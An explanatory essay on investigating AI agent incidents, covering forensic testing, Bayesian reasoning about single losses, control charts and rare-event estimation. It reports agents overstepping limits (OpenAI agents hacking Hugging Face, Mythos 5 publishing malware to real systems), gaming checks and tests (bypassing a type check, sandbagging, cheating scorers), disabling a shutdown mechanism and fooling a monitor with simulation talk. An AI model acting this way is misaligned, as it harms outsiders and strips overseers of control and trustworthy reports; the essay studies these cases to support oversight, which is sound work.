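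| Type of factor | Possible causes of a lost volume | Evidence to test them |
|---|---|---|
| System: training data and feedback, learning method, system prompt, scaffolding | Training rewarded savings and ignored lost data; the scaffolding dropped the owner's name | Training documentation, change logs, the system prompt, logs from each software component |
| Contextual: task definition, tools, information | The instructions left out the cost of a loss; the tool had no undo; the records were out of date | The user's instructions, the records the agent retrieved, tool documentation and permissions, the tool's state before and after |
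| Cognitive: observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | The agent overlooked a name, misread it, chose the worse option or deleted the wrong volume | The agent's written reasoning, its actions and their timestamps |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding is the software that passes information between the model and its tools. If a listed owner never appeared in the agent's reasoning, the agent may have overlooked the name or the scaffolding may have failed to pass it on. A reviewer needs logs from each component to tell which happened.

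Public information is rarely enough to reconstruct an incident. Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. It may have failed to recognize the instructions as hostile, or recognized them and complied anyway. The two faults have different remedies, but which one occurred could not be determined from public information. The model's written reasoning might show which it was, though it does not always reflect what produced the action.

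Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model version and settings, so that investigators can reconstruct the event. They want companies to keep the complete logs and share them on request, since logs often contain private data. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Thirty days would be too short for the sales team's deleted volume, because the team might not open its quarterly report until almost three months after the deletion.

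A reviewer using the framework can conclude that an incident was bad luck by testing and rejecting every hypothesis about the agent's reasoning and recording only a contextual factor, such as outdated records. But the paper's causal chain includes a cognitive error, which encourages reviewers to find one. One of the errors it lists is drawing conclusions from "insufficient information". Read literally, that applies to every loss the storage agent could cause, because an agent with sufficient information would not have deleted live data.

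Whether an agent had enough information depends on how much time and effort getting more would have taken. To record insufficient information as an error, a reviewer should have to name what was missing and show that obtaining it would have been worthwhile on average. The obvious source for the storage agent was a person, but the benefit of asking one does not justify the time and effort, so the agent made no error in deciding alone.

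Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* attributes agent failures to the gap between the operations users authorize and the outcomes agents produce. The storage company, for example, authorized deletions but did not want to lose its sales data. But this gap also exists whenever a sound permission happens to lead to a bad outcome, so finding one does not show that the permission was a mistake.

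### Investigations by outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such events.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports two groups of questions for investigators. The first concerns the behaviour itself. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agent deceived anyone, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group concerns causes, including whether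 particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause.

Many of these questions are about the policy. The record of one run doesn't show what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. This could all take weeks or months, so a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first.

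METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the narrower investigation that followed, in which three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to the text reposted by beSpacific (2026), it did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation. The team still had about 1,300 transcripts to deal with, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of having AI models help read them at roughly $400,000. No company would spend that on an incident involving a $20,000 volume, though it might if it suspected that the same policy was operating in thousands of other places.

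### What "blameless" means for an agent

A postmortem can record a bad decision in full without punishing the person who made it, so blameless review need not excuse bad decisions. Critics' worry that it does has more force against Google's starting assumption that everyone did the right thing with the information they had. Reviewers who assume this will look for missing information and may overlook a bad rule applied to good information, as when an agent reads ownership records and then ignores them. When reviewing an agent, they should investigate whether it did the right thing with what it knew, without assuming the answer.

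The reasons for avoiding blame also change with AI agents. Google's chapter argues that you can't "fix" people but can fix the systems around them. A developer can retrain an agent, so finding that its decision rule was at fault is more useful than finding the same about an engineer. The finding also has wider consequences, because retraining a model can change its behaviour for every company that uses it, whereas disciplining one pilot has little effect on others. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence than a single loss before retraining a model.

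Engineers hide information when they are punished, and training can have a similar effect on a model. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to conceal it. If a developer trains an agent against whatever reviewers find in its written reasoning, that reasoning may be less useful in the next review.

The people around the agent can still hide things, and blaming the agent makes that easy. Allspaw's post criticizes what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that getting rid of careless individuals gets rid of error. Retraining an agent after every loss applies the same theory to software. In the storage example, the office staff would keep clearing the names of departed employees, and the next agent would find the same blanks.

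## Finding out why the agent acted

A delete command looks the same in the log whatever led to it. Suppose the storage agent deletes a volume that the sales team needed. The owner's name may have been missing, so that the agent applied a sound rule to false information. The agent may have made a mistake, such as checking one volume and deleting the next one on the list. Or it may have seen the owner's name, understood that the company wanted such volumes kept, and deleted this one anyway to increase its savings.

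The company should respond differently in each case. If the records were false, it should improve its records and can leave the agent as it is. If the agent mixes up volumes, a small program that compares the volume checked with the volume deleted will catch the error. An agent that knowingly breaks the rule may find a way round that program, so the company would have to cut its permissions, search for other breaches and perhaps replace the model.

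*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (Singh, Kroiz et al., 2026) makes the same argument about an agent that deletes the code monitoring it. If the agent was confused and only trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will get past the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

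They call a harmful act a mistake if the AI system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly went against what the user wanted. By this definition, the blank record and the mixed-up volumes were both mistakes, since the agent did not know it was doing harm in either case. A reviewer still has to separate the two, because only the mix-up is a fault in the agent.

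### Model forensics

Singh and colleagues use the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model did something harmful. The investigator starts by reading the agent's written reasoning for possible explanations. Each explanation predicts what the agent would do if one feature of the situation were different. To test it, the investigator changes that feature, runs the agent many times and counts how often it repeats the act.

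Suppose the storage agent skips its ownership check on some volumes. If it does this to save effort, it should skip the check less often when the lookup takes one step instead of ten. If it has misunderstood which volumes the rule covers, clarifying the rule should reduce the skipping, and shortening the lookup should make no difference. A company that rents its model from a developer can run both tests, because they only require editing the prompt or a tool.

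In this method, a motive is a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Singh and colleagues keep the definition modest because a model may have no coherent, humanlike motives. For example, one part of its network could drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it.

Their worked example is Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it the small coding job of setting up an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data), adding a marker file, and committing that file to the project's history. The project already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors first or get the commit through without fixing them, which its instructions ruled out. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. It often wrote in its reasoning that fixing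 the errors would be a lot of work, and it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding work on purpose. If it was, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the workaround rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead misunderstood and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised this when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

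They then looked for signs that the model knew the developer would object. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work and a broad one. Only the broad review would catch the workaround, so a model trying to hide its cheating should choose the narrow one more often after cheating than after honest work. They saw no such pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but that they could easily be wrong. The model might have noticed the test, failed to see why the choice of review mattered, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

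That last possibility considerably weakens the test of looking for a cover-up. Under the researchers' definition, a model is misaligned only if it knows it is going against the user, but people often disobey instructions knowingly without hiding it. A model that thinks its approach is more proper than the user's has presumably noticed that the two differ. Looking for a cover-up can reveal a model that hides its breaches, but it can also wrongly clear a model that doesn't try to hide them.

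Changing one feature at a time can also understate the effect of causes that act together. In an earlier study, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model raised concerns in the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several concerns at once. The model most often gave a reason other than ethics, so ranking the causes by how often it stated them would have produced the wrong order.

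### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

Singh and colleagues list ten cases in which behaviour that looked sinister had a more ordinary explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The cause was ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, rather than self-preservation, as it had seemed. The behaviour disappeared when researchers told the models that the shutdown took priority.

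In another case, DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often taken the documentation as an instruction to do badly. In a third case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained fake defamatory stories about Anthropic. It had taken the stories for a prompt injection, text planted to hijack a model, which it had learned in training to ignore.

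The researchers picked these cases to make a point, so the list can't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless. It also uses the word "benign" loosely. In one entry, Claude Mythos Preview was so eager to finish its tasks that it took aggressive steps users would not have endorsed. Anthropic now cites reckless behaviour by the same model as an earlier, milder form of misalignment. Eagerness may be a less worrying motive than a hidden aim, but it puts the user's files at just as much risk.

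### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 knew that nobody had authorized them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

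OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, but METR and Redwood think most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

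The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was not checking transcripts in this way, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. This false belief helps explain the attack but doesn't excuse it, because breaking into another company would have been just as wrong if the scorer had worked as they thought.

We have better evidence of what the agents knew than of what they wanted. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that writes this and then joins in has no obvious reason to invent the admission. Acting this way is misalignment under Singh and colleagues' definition.

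A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and took no part in it, and another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Across all the transcripts, METR and Redwood found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone. The agents seldom tried to deceive people, although many planned to deceive the scorer. A test like the one for Kimi, which checks for attempts to hide from a reviewer, might therefore have cleared most of them.

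OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It also found that training had reinforced related kinds of cheating. METR and Redwood could not test any of these explanations by changing the situation, because OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident. To read the transcripts, they also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so their account of the agents' reasons may be too charitable.

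### Anthropic's agents and the simulated internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a flag belonging to a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The models differed in what they believed and in what would have stopped them:

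| Model | What it took its targets to be | What it overlooked | What stopped it in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Repeated signs that the systems were real | An explicit statement that the target was live |
| An internal research model | Machines set up for other competitors, inside a replica of the internet | Much of the evidence from its own tests | Reasoning edited to state that the target was real |
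| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Whether anyone had authorized the attack | An operator's note forbidding access |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | That the machines might belong to outsiders | Not tested |

The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. The research model was also willing to stop. When Anthropic re-ran it with a clear option to give up without penalty, it gave up every time within a few steps of losing its original target.

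In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude appeared to have attacked real targets in the belief that they were simulated. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

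The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called all of this a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. The comparison probably overstates the model's bias towards seeing a simulation, because the fresh copies had not read the original prompt. That prompt included a statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

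In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of re-runs in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up that route every time only when the output included an explicit line that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of re-runs.

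Mythos 5's answers to questions also changed as it worked. When Anthropic paused the transcript near the point where the model settled on its plan and asked it about real-world effects, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that such effects were possible. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, though it had learned nothing in between that justified the change.

### Was the policy sound?

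If Mythos 5 had been in a simulation, publishing the package would have harmed nobody and might have been the intended solution. Publishing it was therefore defensible given the model's belief that it was in a simulation, but it reached that belief by disregarding evidence.

The storage agent could do something similar. Suppose it finds a volume with recent traffic and a listed owner, and decides that the volume is a test copy made to look live. If p is the probability that the volume is live, then on the usual figures the expected value of deleting it is 50 − 20,000p dollars, which is positive only if p is below 1 in 400.

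An agent can fail this test by its own estimate. Anthropic once asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. When Anthropic then asked why it was going ahead, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% at most. For the storage agent, deleting would lose $950 on average at a probability of 5%, and still lose $150 at 1%.

There is a reasonable case that the policy was sound. The people running the test had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access. Models spend much of their training in simulations, where it is correct to conclude that a website is fake. A model that stopped whenever a simulation looked realistic would be useless for security testing. On this view, Mythos 5 applied an acceptable rule to false information, much as the storage agent did after office staff deleted an owner's name, and Mythos 5 gave up its plan when it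 received a definite correction.

Anthropic's decision about which model to release is also defensible. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept failure when a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that this training made the model lazy. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake made with imperfect information.

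But the way an agent interprets evidence is also part of its policy. A reviewer who accepts the agent's belief and judges only the final step would have to approve of an agent that decided every awkward volume was a test copy. Mythos 5 was also able to read most of the evidence correctly, as fresh copies of it showed, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Most importantly, its belief hardly affected its conduct, since it went ahead just as often when it acknowledged that the target might be real. "It thought this was a simulation" is a good defence only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise.

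The case against the policy is stronger. In effect, Mythos 5 went ahead unless it was certain that the target was real, which is a bad rule when a wrong guess harms outsiders and stopping only loses one test result. Anthropic could have known in advance that stopping when in serious doubt was the better rule. But it didn't know that Mythos 5 failed to follow that rule, because it had never tested the model on an exercise with mixed evidence about whether the target was real and no solution within bounds. That makes Anthropic's choice of version easier to excuse, but the agent's policy was still flawed.

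The storage agent that deletes a volume with a blank owner field also acts on a false belief, but any careful reader of the same records would have reached the same conclusion. A reviewer can check this by giving a fresh copy of the agent only the records and the instructions. If the fresh copy also thinks the volume is unused, the records probably caused the mistake. If it sees at once that somebody needs the data, something in the earlier run distorted the agent's reading of the records.

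Opus 4.7 falls between these cases. It knew its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part, because the site was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of re-runs, which is careless. Unlike Mythos 5, it responded to evidence against its belief. When Anthropic added a notice from the target saying that access was not permitted, the share of re-runs in which it touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading.

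### How far to trust an explanation

Several motives can usually explain the same behaviour. Mythos 5 may have partly known that its targets were real, or its habit of continuing may have shaped how it read the evidence without its knowing they were real. Anthropic found support for the second explanation when it reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Neither result rules out the first explanation.

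One way to check an explanation is to see whether it predicts what the model will do when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this automatically. It collects 30 responses to each prompt and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, the proposed explanation for a coding error by a model called Gemma was that the parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

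Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI predictor was given a transcript and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Predictors with one of three such tools did no better than those with only the transcript. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never revealed that one had caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might do better on deliberate deception. Until someone shows that they do, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

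This affects how much weight to give one of Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5. In 19% of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, a tool of this kind picked up a signal that they were real. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive. The re-runs with edited evidence are much stronger, because they measured what the model did. CHIVE's experiments also measure behavior, but the explanations its investigator writes from them may be incomplete or partly wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues don't treat those explanations as established.

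An agent's written reasoning can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A reviewer could similarly judge the storage agent's commands and their results before reading the agent's account of them. The reviewer should still read the reasoning afterward, because it is the best source of possible explanations.

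Agents may also notice that they are in a test. Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that only notices that its surroundings seem artificial from one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The second is a greater threat to an investigation. In their email study, Kimi K2.5 sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test, but it behaved almost identically whether or not it did.

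Recreating the Anthropic incidents gives unreliable evidence if the model even suspects a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the conditions artificially, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they were wrong. A storage company that tests its agent on invented volumes has the same problem, since an agent that recognizes them as fake can delete them without doing any harm. Copies of real volumes, with their real records, would make a better test.

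## How much one incident says about the policy

The logs don't always show whether the storage agent checks for owners. They may be incomplete, or the agent may have checked this time but skip the check at other times. The loss itself is then evidence that the agent doesn't always check, because an agent that never checks destroys live data 20 times as often as one that always does.

### Updating on one loss

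Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the loss = odds before × (chance of a loss if the agent skips the check ÷ chance of a loss if it checks)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 1/100 divided by 1/2,000, or 20. Suppose the reviewer had put the chance that the agent skips its check at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. After one loss, the odds are 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. A reviewer who started at 1% would end at only 17%.

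Baron and Hershey, whose experiments demonstrated outcome bias, thought that judging by outcomes was sometimes reasonable. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) criticized research on the practice for failing to establish that it was a bias. If bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, people who can't see the whole decision are right to let the outcome influence them. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that the criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that a policy was bad because there was a loss and bad policies cause losses. Some reviewers reason like that, but a reviewer who uses Bayes' rule avoids the fallacy by also considering how often sound policies cause losses.

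A more serious problem is that the ratio of 20 applies to a deletion chosen for review without knowing its outcome. Incident reviewers open a file because something was lost, and any agent that deletes enough volumes will eventually cause a loss. A loss therefore proves little unless reviewers know how many deletions the agent made before it happened.

### Counting the uneventful deletions

Suppose this was the only loss in the agent's 2,000 deletions. With a loss rate of p, the chance of exactly one loss is 2,000 × p × (1 − p)^1,999.

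| Agent | Loss rate | Expected losses in 2,000 | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 37% |
| Skips 1 check in 20 | About 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 28% |
| Never checks | 1 in 100 | 20 | 4 in 100 million |

The same loss that raised the reviewer's suspicion from 10% to 69% now lowers it to about 1 in 90 million, because an agent that never checks should have lost about 20 volumes by this point. With a probability that small, the reviewer should worry more about whether the company heard about every loss.

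The record is much less useful for detecting an agent that skips 1 check in 20. If the reviewer had thought there was a 10% chance of this, one loss in 2,000 deletions would only lower that to about 8%. If the agent does skip checks at that rate, it would take about 17,000 deletions on average for the losses to favour that explanation by 20 to 1, which is nearly a year and a half at 1,000 deletions a month. Reading the logs of 60 ordinary deletions would be far quicker, since such an agent has a 95% chance of skipping the check on at least one of them.

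### When the outcome adds nothing

The economist Bengt Holmstrom worked out when an extra piece of evidence about somebody's conduct is worth using. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and has to base pay on results. He proved that a further signal can make both of them better off if, and only if, it is informative, meaning that it reveals something about the worker's effort that the result does not. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the worker's action. The signal is worthless if their joint probability splits into two parts:

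f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The action then affects only h, which doesn't depend on y. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the same principle in terms of likelihood ratios: a signal has value if and only if it changes the ratio.

If a complete log shows that the agent checked the volume, the loss provides no further evidence about whether it checked. A reviewer who still treats the loss as a sign that the agent didn't check is showing outcome bias. The loss is still evidence about whether deletion after a check really fails only once in 2,000 times, so reviewers need to be clear about which question they are using it to answer.

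Holmstrom's analysis of accident insurance also applies to the size of a loss. If taking care changes the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage, and the insurer is indifferent to risk, the best contract charges the customer a fixed sum per accident, however large the damage. Checking for an owner affects whether the agent destroys live data but not how valuable that data is, so losing a customer database is no stronger evidence of a skipped check than losing a sales report. The database loss would be stronger evidence if a careful agent checked valuable volumes more thoroughly.

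In another of his examples, a repairman maintains some of a machine's parts. He should earn more if a part outside his control causes the machine to fail than if one of his own parts does. In both cases, his pay should rise with the time the machine ran before failing, because that time is evidence of good work, as the storage agent's uneventful deletions are.

Only the reasoning about evidence in Holmstrom's model applies to AI agents. The model's penalties are incentives for a worker who dislikes effort, and the employer can already predict what that worker will do under a given contract. The reviewer of an AI agent is still trying to find out what its policy is.

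### How closely the record fixes the rate

The company also knows the loss rate only roughly. One loss in 2,000 deletions gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. If the true rate were at the low end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or more losses in 2,000 deletions, and if it were at the high end, there would be a 2.5% chance of one or none.

That range is too wide to show whether the policy is sound. Asking a person becomes the better policy if checked deletion fails more than about once in 1,070 times. At 1 in 360, checked deletion would lose about $6 a volume, while asking would earn about $24. Ten losses in 20,000 deletions would narrow the range to between 1 in 4,200 and 1 in 1,100, which is just enough to favour checked deletion. Collecting that much evidence would take 20 months.

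When an agent has had no losses, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the loss rate at about 3/n after n trials. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the loss rate p. After 2,000 deletions without a loss, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 667. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 2,000 would take 6,000 deletions without a loss.

Some harms are too rare for a company to estimate their rate by counting incidents. Suppose the agent might also wipe the company's backups once in a million deletions. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take 3 million deletions without a wipe, or 250 years at the current pace. A clean record therefore provides almost no evidence about a harm this rare. The company has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the agent's permissions allow it to reach the backups.

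But if such a harm happens, a single incident can be very strong evidence that the true rate is higher than estimated. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing the harm within 2,000 deletions is 1 in 500. If the reviewer had previously allowed even a 1% chance that the true rate was 1 in 2,000, the incident would raise that to about 76%. The calculation has to include every company that uses the agent, though. At a rate of one in a million, 500 companies that each delete 2,000 volumes should expect one such loss between them, and it will look extraordinary to the company that suffers it.

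### Estimating very rare behaviour

A developer can look for rare behaviour by running the model far more often than any one customer does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

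Estimating the probability of a rare harmful answer by brute force takes many samples, so researchers have used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version and sampled from that. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model usually lacks. The tests covered only single answers, not long runs by agents.

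In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to forecast rare behaviours in larger deployments. They scored each query by how likely it was to produce the bad behaviour, fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and used it to predict the highest score in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

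Estimates become less dependable as the behaviour gets rarer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copied partial answers that seemed to be heading towards the rare event, dropped some of the others, and adjusted the weights to compensate. They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic output about 1.2 times per 100,000 samples in a reference run of 1,048,576. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method came close to that rate on average, but the spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself. The gain over ordinary sampling was about twofold at best.

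In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models. Methods that searched for inputs that would trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The better choice depended on which error would do more harm. If the risk is losing all the backups, overestimating it leads to an unnecessary safeguard, while underestimating it may mean having no safeguard.

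### Control charts

Once the company has an expected loss rate, it can watch for changes. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist working for the Bell telephone system, distinguished the variation that a process always produces (now called common-cause variation) from variation with a particular, identifiable cause (special-cause variation). His control chart plots results over time, with limits usually set three standard deviations from the average. A result outside the limits is a reason to look for something that has changed.

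The storage agent's expected loss is 0.5 volumes a month. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its average, so the upper limit is 0.5 + 3 × √0.5, or about 2.6. The company should therefore look for a change when it loses three or more volumes in a month.

| Agent | Average losses a month | Chance of three or more | Average wait for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
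| Always checks | 0.5 | 1.4% | 70 months (a false alarm) |
| Skips 1 check in 20 | About 1 | 7.6% | 13 months |
| Never checks | 10 | 99.7% | 1 month |

Two or more losses in a month should happen about once a year by chance. If the company rewrites the agent's rules each time, it is treating common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. Such changes can make a stable process worse, as the statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated with a funnel and marbles.

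A control chart detects changes, so it can miss a policy that was flawed from the start. An agent that has never checked for owners loses about ten volumes every month, and a chart centred on the agent's own average would show these losses as normal. The company should centre the chart on the loss rate it accepted when it adopted the policy. A signal may also have a cause unrelated to the agent. If many employees leave in the same month and office staff clear their names from the records, losses will rise even though the agent behaves as before.

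### Systematic and random errors

Two agents can have the same loss rate but fail in different ways. Suppose one skips its check at random on 1 volume in 20, while another always skips it for volumes in an old format, which make up 1 in 20. If both kinds of volume are equally risky, each agent loses about 1 volume in 1,000. But the agent with the format problem will skip the check every time it handles the same old-format volume, while the other usually won't repeat its mistake.

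A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme measured this difference in existing models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. For the storage agents, a completed check scores 1 and a skipped one scores 0. The agent that skips at random averages 0.95 on every volume, so its bias² is 0.05², or 0.0025, and its variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Variance therefore makes up 95% of its error, while all of the error for the agent with the format problem is bias.

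The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on a single question, runs that were longer than usual had more inconsistent errors, though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error from variance stayed the same or rose. Averaging several answers to a science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, but an agent can't average its attempts at an action it can take only once, such as deleting a particular volume.

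Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results suggest that a mistake late in a long run is weak evidence of what the agent would do in the same situation again. The study used models from the summer of 2025 and mostly tasks with known right answers, so its findings may not apply to newer agents doing messier work.

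Random error in this sense is different from bad luck, because an agent's tendency to skip checks is part of its policy. High variance also doesn't make an attack an accident or rule out a worrying motive. For example, Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack in about 45% of Anthropic's re-runs, so slightly more than half of its error would be variance by this measure.

### What breaks the calculation

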